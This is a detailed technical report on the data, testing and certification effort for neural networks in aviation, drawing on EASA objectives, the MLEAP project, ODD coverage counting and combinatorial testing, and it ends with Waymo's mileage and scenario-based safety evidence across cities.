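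*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of the resulting W-shaped process. After setting the requirements, developers prepare the data, train the network and test it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again. An independent check confirms that they used the data correctly throughout, and ordinary system tests come last.

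In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA turns this process into 46 numbered objectives for requirements, data, learning and implementation. The same objectives apply to a network with a thousand weights and one with a billion, and none requires a separate justification for each weight. The table shows the main objectives about data. The last column is a judgment based on the work each step involves.

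| Step | Objective | Main human work | What the effort grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe operating conditions | DA-03 | Choosing parameters and ranges, expert review | Number of conditions and their interactions |
| Set data quality requirements | DA-04 | Writing and reviewing the requirements | Kinds of data, assurance level |
| Collect data | DM-01 | Making recordings, dealing with suppliers | Range and rarity of conditions |
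| Label data | DM-02 | Marking and checking examples | Number and difficulty of examples |
| Prepare data | DM-03 to DM-05 | Cleaning, converting, documenting | Number of sources and processing steps |
| Separate the data sets | DM-06 | Keeping test data apart and replacing it | Rounds of testing and retraining |
| Verify the data | DM-07, DM-08 | Expert analysis | Operating conditions, complexity of inputs |

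### Describing the operating conditions

EASA distinguishes the operating domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the part that contains the network. Objective DA-03 asks the developer to list the parameters that define the ODD and trace them to the system's operating domain where they correspond. These parameters are measurable or describable conditions, not the network's weights.

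EASA lists runway debris detection as one use at airports. The operating domain of a debris detector might include the time of day, the weather and the runway surface. The detector's operational design domain (ODD) would also include conditions that affect the camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, the detector might work at 300 meters by day but only 100 meters at night.

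The developer can make the ODD narrower than the operating domain, for example by excluding fog. The developer then doesn't need to show that the detector performs well in fog, but the system must recognize fog and respond safely. EASA therefore expects requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting inputs outside it. Some of the effort moves from collecting data to building and testing a monitor.

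Experts also have to review whether the parameters, ranges and interactions are correct and complete. This is fairly easy for an altitude or a speed but much harder for images, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use, so how to achieve the objectives remains open.

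Objective DA-04 then calls for data quality requirements. For each type of data that represents an ODD parameter, EASA's suggested method covers nine characteristics, including accuracy, resolution, origin, format and the quality of the labels. If the detector's ODD has 12 parameters, each with its own type of data, the developers have up to 108 characteristics to specify, regardless of how many images they collect.

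The assurance level affects how strict these requirements are. EASA suggests that it could tolerate some overlap between the training and test data at low criticality, but it expects strict independence at higher levels.

### Collecting, labeling and preparing data

Most of the networks that EASA's guidance covers use supervised learning, in which every training example has a label giving the right answer. Objective DM-02 requires the labels to meet the quality requirements, and EASA warns that labeling can take a lot of effort, especially when people have to mark objects in images.

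Suppose the detector's developers use 200,000 training images, 30,000 validation images to compare versions, and 30,000 test images. At one minute per image, labeling takes about 4,300 hours, or 29 COCOMO person-months. With unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data, only the test set would need labels, and labeling would take 500 hours. But EASA initially limits that approach to Level D because some of the other evidence is harder to produce.

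The size of a network can affect the amount of labeling indirectly. If the developers choose a larger network, they might label ten times as many training images to make good use of it, even though the ODD is the same. They could avoid much of the extra labeling by starting from a network that someone else has trained. The number of test images needn't change in either case.

Data preparation is also a very significant part of the effort of building a machine-learning component, according to EASA. Developers convert units, fill gaps in radar tracks, correct errors and decide what to do with unusual values. They have to document these operations and make them reproducible, because a cleaning rule can remove important data. For example, a rule that deletes unusually dark images might delete most of those taken at night.

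Once engineers have checked a program that prepares images from one camera, they can run it on a million more images from that camera with little extra work. A second camera with a different format or color balance needs new checks. Human effort therefore probably grows more with the number of sources and processing steps than with the number of images.

### Keeping the test data independent

Objective DM-06 divides the data into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions, and the test set to evaluate the result. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two.

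That rule is not enough for video, because consecutive frames are separate data points that show almost the same scene. Developers can avoid splitting near-copies between the sets by keeping all the frames from one flight, or even one airport, in the same set.

EASA also notes that developers may need a new test set each time they correct the data or the training after a poor result. If the detector goes through five such rounds, its developers need 150,000 test images instead of 30,000. Cima and colleagues let developers evaluate several models on one test set, but only under careful control.

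At the end of the process, objective DM-08 requires developers to confirm that the test data covers the whole ODD. The data has to be complete, with enough examples of all the relevant conditions, and representative, with examples that follow the right distribution. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. The number of boxes multiplies with every added ODD parameter, so this quickly becomes impractical. For the final performance checks, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters.

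### Whether anyone can measure completeness

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet the hardest objectives. Airbus Protect, LNE (a French testing laboratory) and Numalis (a software company) carried it out, using three aviation tasks.

| Task | Goal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | No more than 10% of words wrong | Noise, fast speech and accents |
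| Finding damage on aircraft | 95% accuracy | Detecting dents and lightning strikes in images |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | Match the original lookup tables | Fitting every point in the tables |

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, including technical requirements, the development process and other aspects of data quality. The team reviewed over 80 references and tested the most promising methods, first on small data sets and then on larger ones and the aviation tasks.

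Some of the methods EASA mentions produce results that need interpretation. Principal component analysis, for example, reduces data with many dimensions to a two- or three-dimensional plot. An empty area in the plot may mean that the data set lacks some kind of input, or it may represent a combination that never occurs, and an expert has to decide which. Two very different images can also end up close together in the plot.

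None of the methods the consortium tested could isolate even a subset of the factors, and the analysis of speech data produced no helpful results. The consortium still found many of the methods useful for structuring an assessment, but concluded that none was sufficient alone and that all needed rigorous expert analysis. Neither the number of images in a data set nor the number of ODD parameters gives a reliable estimate of how long experts will need to judge whether the data is complete.

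The consortium recommends that developers use the ODD to decide in advance which data to collect, then use the trained network's mistakes to find where the data is weak. This is sensible, but it means repeating the work. Each round can require new images, new labels and another expert review, and nobody knows beforehand how many rounds a project will need.

### Where network size still matters

Objective LM-04 asks for a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse the network could perform in use than during development. EASA gives a formula for calculating one from the training data, using the network's VC dimension, d, and the number of training examples, n:

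gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that the gap is under one percentage point. The table compares how many training examples this formula requires with how many test examples Hoeffding's inequality requires. It uses the number of parameters as the VC dimension, which is probably too low for deep networks.

| Network | Parameters | Training examples needed | Test examples needed |
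|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 1.6 billion | 15,000 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 17 trillion | 15,000 |

EASA concludes from the first CoDANN project that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers use an unreasonable amount of training data. It hopes for better bounds, but in the meantime developers can use bounds derived from a large, separate test set.

Some other ways of estimating generalization may be misleading. The MLEAP Consortium warns that certain norm-based measures, which use the size of a network's weights to judge its complexity, correlate negatively with generalization. A developer who relied on one could choose the network that does worse on new data.

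Network size can also affect assurance effort through the hardware. EASA expects ordinary software standards, such as DO-178C, to cover most of the work of installing a trained network on an aircraft. A small network may run on a conventional processor, but a large one may need a graphics processing unit (GPU). Existing guidance doesn't fully cover GPUs, partly because simultaneous operations can interfere with one another in complicated ways. The extra effort would jump when the network outgrows the conventional processor, rather than increase steadily with every added parameter.

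### More data without more coverage

A million more images of dry runways in daylight would make the detector's data set larger without covering any new conditions. Images of rare conditions are usually the expensive ones to collect. Suppose the developers record at random times and want 1,000 images of each condition in the following table.

| Condition | Share of use | Images to record for 1,000 examples |
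|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 70% | 1,430 |
| Day, wet | 20% | 5,000 |
| Night, no snow | 9.9% | 10,100 |
| Night, snow | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

About 10,000 images are enough for the first three conditions, but snow at night raises the total to a million. The developers could avoid most of that recording by sending a crew out whenever it snows. They would still have to wait for several snowy nights, since 1,000 images from one night are weak evidence about other snowy nights.

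A test set with 1,000 images of each condition is also unrepresentative. If the detector is wrong on 5% of snowy night images and on no others, its error rate is 1.25% on the test set but only 0.005% in use. The developers can correct for this by weighting each result by the condition's share of use. They need a reliable operational profile to do so, but EASA considers information about such distributions one of the main difficulties in judging completeness.

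EASA allows developers to fill gaps with altered copies of real images or with synthetic data from simulators. It prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data as a supplement where appropriate, for example at the limits of what an aircraft can do. Simulated snow costs little per image, but someone has to show that it resembles real snow in the ways that affect the detector. Developers can also exclude snowy nights from the ODD, which avoids that work but makes the detector less useful.

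EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate an existing calculation. Their test data can come entirely from an accurate model of that calculation. For ACAS Xu, the lookup tables supply the correct outputs, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

### Wrong labels

Labels are evidence too, and people make mistakes in labeling. A wrong test label can make a correct answer look like a failure, but engineers can find such errors by reviewing each disagreement between the detector and the labels.

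Labeling mistakes are harder to find when the network learns to repeat them. If the labelers overlook small dark bolts in both the training and test images, the detector may learn to ignore them and still get a perfect test score. Two people could label each image separately, which doubles the work, but small dark bolts are hard for everyone to see. The two labelers' mistakes would probably coincide more often than by chance, as the failures of separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

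EASA responds by asking developers to write and review labeling rules, set quality requirements for outside suppliers, and pay special attention to verifying the labels. It also warns about errors from cameras, sampling, data cleaning and reliance on a single source. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't specify how accurate the labels must be. A claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 requires labels accurate enough to reveal errors that rare, so stricter claims increase the effort for each label as well as the number of tests.

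### Data the developer never saw

Many developers start with a network that another company or an open-source project has trained. They may know little about its training data, and nobody could review every example if the model was trained on much of the public internet.

Under EASA's guidance, developers who use a supplier's trained network without further training have to prepare their own test set and show that the network suits its intended function. They can rely on the supplier's documentation for several learning objectives, including the one on the generalization bound, but those objectives apply in full if the documentation is inadequate. If the developers train the network further on their own data (transfer learning), nearly all the data and learning objectives apply to that additional training.

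This approach limits the work of using a pretrained network, because developers don't have to reconstruct its original data set. But it makes it harder to show that the test set is independent. If the developers test on public images of runways, some of those images may have been in the original data set. New, private test images avoid the problem but cost more to collect.

EASA also requires developers to identify a ready-made network's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. This is clear for conventional software, where an engineer can disable a menu option or a block of code. But a large pretrained network has no complete list of functions, and the same weights may contribute to several of them. The developer may be able to restrict the network's inputs and outputs, which is easier to verify but leaves the unused functions in the network.

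### One constituent, whatever its size

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for learning assurance through a joint committee that SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, and EUROCAE formed in 2019. The standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft, introduces the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. The standard treats the constituent as "a single entity for assurance purposes".

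Under this definition, a single constituent could contain either the 45 networks of ACAS Xu or one large image model, so the number of constituents is a poor basis for a cost estimate. The definition does clearly separate the system around the constituent, where conventional methods apply, from the requirements, data and learning inside it, which the new process covers.

The draft covers only networks that learn offline from labeled examples and do not change in service, and it applies only up to DAL C, the level for major failures. Dmitriev and colleagues had shown that developers could meet the existing objectives at DAL D without tracing weights. The draft extends coverage to DAL C by replacing the missing low-level requirements with evidence about data and learning.

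Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also initially reject networks at Levels A and B, the two highest. Developers can't avoid this limit by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system. No one can yet say how much more data evidence those levels would require, because neither EASA's initial guidance nor the draft standard allows networks there.

### The state of the rules

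The standard has taken longer than its writers planned. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed it as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027.

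EASA is also turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out general requirements for AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's explanation that organizations would have to define each system's operational domain and ensure that the training, validation and test data represent it. The proposal also rules out learning during operation.

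Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June, with comments due by August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present. Reinforcement learning is hard to assess through training data because the system learns by trying actions, often in a simulator, so there may be no fixed set of labeled examples to inspect. Assessors would probably need evidence about the simulator and the rewards as well.

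The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Its research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one case in which the FAA approved a method of compliance for a neural network function. Collins Aerospace used a compact network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Before the approval, the company classified the function at Level D and gave the FAA descriptions of the network's intended use, ODD, training data and test results. The agency settles such questions case by case, so another developer may have to negotiate its own method. That would add work for each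 application, regardless of the amount of data.

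## Counting combinations of operating conditions

EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into boxes but does not specify how large the boxes should be or how many a developer has to fill. To count the combinations, an engineer has to divide each condition into ranges, called bins, and multiply the numbers of bins together. Each combination of bins is called a cell.

### The cells of a collision-avoidance system

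In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this for VerticalCAS, an open-source system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They used the system's five variables as the ODD.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after fixing two variables |
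|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible advisories | 9 | 1 |

The full count is 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9, or 55,296,000 cells. Fixing two of the variables leaves 192,000, and two rules about which encounters matter reduce that to 76,416. The team's earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.62%.

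The rows fell in only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, an average of about 305 rows per occupied cell. The rules later removed more than two-thirds of these occupied cells. The team had expected low coverage because nobody had designed the simulations to fill cells. The number of cells depends only on the conditions and the bins, so a larger network would not change it.

### What each reduction assumes

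Most of the reduction comes from fixing the two variables. Using a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed assumes that the other aircraft flies level, so the result doesn't apply when it is climbing or descending. The team dropped the previous advisory because it is there to stop the advice from flipping back and forth and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, so a test in one cell can leave eight networks untested there. Counting all nine advisories would raise the total from 76,416 to 687,744.

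The first of the two rules comes from physics. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically. An aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second, so the largest altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict is:

altitude difference = 100 feet + 53.3 feet × seconds remaining

With ten seconds left, the formula allows a difference of up to 633 feet, and the team removed cells with larger differences. From about 26 seconds on, it allows the full 1,500 feet, so the team removed none. If the other aircraft could also maneuver, the closing speed could double, and the team would remove fewer cells.

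The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart, for example when the pilot's own aircraft is lower and descending. Stefani and colleagues consider these cells non-critical and say that their method discards no safety-relevant combination. The second rule is less convincing than the first, because the aircraft will keep moving apart only if the network doesn't interfere. A wrong advisory to climb could make a safe encounter dangerous, and full coverage under this count would not require testing for it.

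Covering a cell is also weak evidence that the network behaves correctly there. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single data point, and they stress that this shows only that the cell was exercised. By the zero-failure rule, claiming with 95% confidence that a cell's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests with no failures. Doing that separately for all 76,416 cells would take about 23 million tests. A computer can run that many for VerticalCAS, where lookup tables supply the right answers.

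### Testing pairs and triples

Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, uses fewer tests than filling every cell would. It requires only that every combination of values for any t conditions appear in at least one test. The following four tests cover every pair of values (t = 2) for three conditions of the runway-debris detector.

| Test | Light | Runway | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clean |
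| 2 | Day | Wet | Dirty |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dirty |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Clean |

Testing all combinations would take eight tests. The four tests would expose a failure that happens whenever the lens is dirty and the runway is wet, but not one that also requires darkness.

The savings grow quickly with the number of conditions. For k conditions with v values each, there are v^k combinations in total, but the number of t-way tests grows only roughly in proportion to:

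v^t × log k

If the detector has 12 conditions with five values each, there are about 244 million combinations. The table shows roughly how the effort would grow from there.

| Change | All combinations | Pairs (t = 2) | Four-way (t = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 conditions instead of 12 | × 244 million | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| 10 values instead of 5 | × 4,096 | × 4 | × 16 |

Adding conditions therefore adds few tests in t-way testing, while dividing them more finely adds many. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends at most eight to ten values per condition. It describes a panel of 34 on/off switches that can be set in 17 billion ways, for which 33 tests cover every combination of positions for any three switches and 85 cover every combination for any four.

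Their other example is an Android app that has to work across 172,800 combinations of nine phone settings. At 15 minutes each, testing them all would take about 24 staff-years. Covering every combination of values for any two settings takes 29 tests, or about seven hours. Doing the same for any four settings takes 625 tests, or 156 hours, about one COCOMO person-month.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

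These savings are useful only if failures depend on few conditions at a time. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on this for conventional software. The table shows the share of failures that took a given number of factors or fewer to trigger.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
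| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| TCAS, aircraft collision avoidance | – | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

Researchers planted the TCAS faults, but the others occurred naturally. None of the failures took more than six factors to trigger. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

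Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because most branches in software depend on only a few variables. Of 7,685 branching statements in avionics software, 74% depended on one variable and 99.3% on four or fewer. A test can reach a mistake behind a two-variable branch by setting just those two variables. A neural network has no such branches written by a programmer, and its output can depend on thousands of pixels at once, so this explanation doesn't apply. Experiments are needed to find out whether the pattern holds anyway.

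In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four small open models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of an image change with a question change. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single changes, they got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination. One model answered correctly when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question was slightly garbled, but changed its answer from "black" to "brown" when both were altered.

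Pairwise testing found fewer vulnerable questions than running the strongest combinations. If a tester treats the kind and strength of the image change and of the question change as four separate factors, 25 tests cover every pair of values, but those tests found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. The 25 strongest combinations found 65–68%. If the tester instead treats each of the 20 image changes as one value of a single factor, and does the same for the question changes, covering every pair means running all 400 combinations.

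*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results. Three kinds of change at six severity levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three changes. The method runs the tests with one or two changes and trains a small auxiliary model on the results to predict the rest. On five image and language tasks, it predicted average accuracy under three or four simultaneous changes with an error below 7%, and needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network.

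The two results are compatible because one concerns average performance and the other concerns individual failures. In Wan and Wang's experiment, fewer than 0.6% of individual tests that combined changes failed on questions that had survived each change alone. Such rare failures hardly affect an average, and an estimate with an error of several percent would miss them. Testing few factors at a time may therefore be enough to estimate a network's overall performance, but there is little basis for treating it as effectively exhaustive.

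### How long the list becomes

All these counts start from a list of conditions. VerticalCAS has five, but a car on public roads has far more. US government guidance from 2017 lists road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) set out to list what "other" includes, based on their work with various autonomous vehicle projects.

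Their list has 50 entries in four groups: operating conditions, objects and events, maneuvers, and faults. Most entries cover several factors. The weather and environment entry has 11, from icing to electromagnetic interference, and dividing each into only three levels gives 177,147 combinations. Other entries include blue stop signs, funeral processions, street dining, chairs that people use to reserve parking spaces, half-full tankers and smashed insects on a sensor. Even if each of the 50 entries had only two settings, there would be about 10^15 combinations.

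Koopman and Fratrik say developers must either make sure the car handles the combinations across all four groups or declare them outside its domain. They also expect their list to be incomplete. T-way testing works well with a long list but can't reveal a missing entry. A team that never thought of parking chairs could cover 100% of its cells without ever testing the car with them.

### Who chooses the bins

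For ordinary software, Kuhn and colleagues recommend taking the bins from the specification. If an access system admits employees from 9 am to 5 pm, the program should treat 10:20 am and 2:33 pm alike, so one test can cover both, with extra tests around the two boundaries. A network's specification has no such boundaries. The debris detector may start missing bolts at a brightness that nobody chose and that engineers can find only by testing.

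Experts therefore have to use judgment to set the bin widths. Stefani and colleagues recommend finer bins where a variable matters more for safety, although they used equal bins in their demonstration. Halving the width of the bins for altitude, vertical speed and time would turn 192,000 cells into about 1.5 million. A developer could also raise the coverage score by making the bins wider.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes the more principled rule of dividing the operating conditions until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each cell. But Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly ever do this systematically, and they would need many test results just to define the cells.

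Another option is to derive the domain from recorded data. The method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, gives each new condition a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded one, then combines the scores:

membership = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × …

If a condition has scores of 0.5 and 0.4 for two recorded flights and zero for the rest, its membership is 0.7. The condition belongs to the domain if its membership exceeds a threshold, which the developers calibrate on recordings they have set aside. The method can follow irregular shapes, whereas a simple boundary around all the data may enclose conditions that never occur.

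This saves experts from describing how dozens of conditions interact, but they still choose which conditions to measure. It also makes coverage partly circular, since a domain built around the recorded data will contain data nearly everywhere. If nobody recorded a snowy night, the domain may leave out snowy nights, even though the detector will encounter them.

### Cells for images

Dividing images by their pixels doesn't work. There are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. Pixel cells also group images badly. Moving the camera slightly changes most of the pixels but not the right answer, while a runway with a small bolt on it is dangerous even though its image differs from that of a clear runway by only a few pixels.

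Testers instead have to divide images by what they show. In Wiesbrock's example of a network that tells dogs from cats, one cell contains brown dogs with long snouts. For the debris detector, a cell might be "bolt, wet concrete, night". This keeps the number of cells manageable, but a person or another program has to assign each image to a cell. Each cell contains far more variety than one in VerticalCAS, which spans only 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. A single photograph of a bolt on wet concrete at night is therefore much weaker evidence about its cell than a single test in VerticalCAS is about its own.

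### Weighting cells by use

Coverage counts every cell equally, but people encounter some far more often than others. Wiesbrock points out that combinatorial tests also include rare and common conditions about equally often. The measured error rate can then be far from the rate in use, as in the earlier example of snowy nights.

One remedy is to allocate tests to each cell in proportion to its share of use. A more efficient rule for estimating an overall error rate is to allocate them in proportion to that share multiplied by the standard deviation of the cell's results, which is √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate p. The table shows 10,000 tests of the debris detector divided between day, with 99% of use and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and night, with 1% of use and an error rate of 1 in 100.

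| Rule | Day tests | Night tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| In proportion to use | 9,900 | 100 |
| Share of use × standard deviation | 9,100 | 900 |

The last rule gives night nine times its share of use because results vary more at night. It requires a rough estimate of the error rates in advance, and like the other two, it does not account for how much harm each error would do.

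Weighting also requires a probability for every cell, and 12 conditions with five values each produce 244 million cells, too many for anyone to estimate. In Wiesbrock's method, experts state how common each value is by itself, which takes only 48 independent numbers, and describe the main dependencies, such as colder weather in winter. An algorithm then fills in the probabilities of the combinations. The human work therefore grows with the number of conditions and dependencies instead of the number of cells. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models gave better estimates than combinatorial selection.

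Once cells have probabilities, Stefani and colleagues would allow the rarest ones to be dropped only if the certification authority accepts it. Koopman and Fratrik warn that unlikely events happen often in a large fleet. A situation that comes up once in a million hours of driving would occur about every 50 days among 10,000 cars that each drive two hours a day.

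## Autonomous vehicles as their operating domains expand

Companies that run self-driving cars need new evidence whenever they take the same system to another city, kind of road or climate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has done this many times and described much of the process publicly. It doesn't publish the engineering hours behind each expansion, so this section uses dates, miles and numbers of tests as rough measures of effort.

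### What mileage can show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can support a claim about injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving alone.

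Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles, with people ready to take over. Waymo passed a million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 270 million such miles in five metropolitan areas, roughly 100 million of them in the previous six months. At that pace, another 275 million would take about 17 months.

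The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. By late 2025, Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes, both of which other road users appear to have caused. If both count as failures, the exact rule requires about 580 million miles. An assessor could exclude crashes that the Waymo car didn't cause, but would then have to exclude the same kind of crash from the human rate. The miles also come from many software versions and mostly from city streets, whereas the US death rate includes rural roads and freeways.

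A pooled total also hides differences between cities. The table uses figures from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which combines crash reports to the US road-safety regulator with estimates of Waymo's mileage. The crash counts cover June 2025 to April 2026 and include minor crashes, regardless of fault.

| Area | Driverless miles up to December 2025 | Estimated miles in the crash period | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
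|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 million | 46.6 million | 134 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 53.6 million | 36.4 million | 254 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 million | 25.7 million | 186 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 10.8 million | 7.3 million | 74 | 10.2 |

The rate for Austin is probably too high, because the paper divides recent miles among the cities by their all-time shares, which undercounts miles in Austin, where the service was new and growing. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is harder to dismiss, and it means that a good record in Phoenix would have been a poor forecast for San Francisco. Even with no deaths, Austin's 10.8 million miles would support only the claim that the death rate is below 28 per 100 million miles, about 25 times the human rate.

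The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo estimates that the reduction in serious-injury crashes amounts to 55 crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and about three for Waymo. In a city with 6% of the miles, human drivers would have had only three or four of those 58 crashes. Even if Waymo had none there, that would be barely enough to show that it is safer than human drivers, and not enough to show a 95% reduction.

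### Scenario tests for a second city

These miles come too late to help a company decide whether to start driving in a new city, so Waymo relies heavily on simulation for that decision. It had driven 10 million miles on public roads and nearly 7 billion in simulation, according to its *Where next 10 million miles will take us* (2018). By 2026 the simulated total was in the tens of billions. An assessor can't simply put simulated miles into the zero-failure rule, because dangerous situations may be more or less common in the simulator than on the road, and simulated drivers may react differently from real ones.

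Waymo's scenario tests avoid the problem of frequency because they don't estimate a crash rate. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used them when it moved from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the team compares Waymo's software with a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the road. The team sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries, so good results with cars can't offset bad results with cyclists.

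The team started with the Chandler scenarios. It dropped those involving roundabouts or faster roads, because the new service had no roundabouts and a maximum speed limit of 30 miles per hour instead of 45. It added scenarios for light-rail crossings. To find less obvious differences, it analyzed recordings from cars that Waymo's specialists had driven in the new areas.

| What the recordings and maps showed | Compared with the Chandler area |
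|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 8 to 9 times as many |
| More than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds (San Francisco) | 50 times as likely |
| Scooter and skateboard riders passing close and fast | 17 times as frequent |
| Street parking | 34% more |

Engineers then built scenarios for situations that the old set covered poorly, such as a pedestrian suddenly leaving a crowd and stepping into the road, or someone jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

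People do most of the work of choosing and building scenarios, and computers rerun them for each software version. Waymo aims to finish the evaluation within several weeks of choosing a version. Before each launch of driverless service, staff also repeat about 70 scenarios on a test track, using mannequins, to check that the simulator doesn't undercount collisions. Adding one weather condition can double the computing. Because the new domain included light fog, the team reran the whole set with simulated fog.

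The set still had gaps. Specialists had taken control of test cars on the road, and simulations of what would otherwise have happened produced 419 collisions in which Waymo's car was responding to someone else. The set had no matching scenario for 106 of these, or 25%. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Kusano and colleagues added scenarios to cover the missing cases and argue that this process converges on a representative set. Their argument would be more convincing if they showed the missing share falling from one round, or one city, to the next. A quarter is a lot to miss after a systematic analysis, and it suggests that completing the set still requires driving in the new place.

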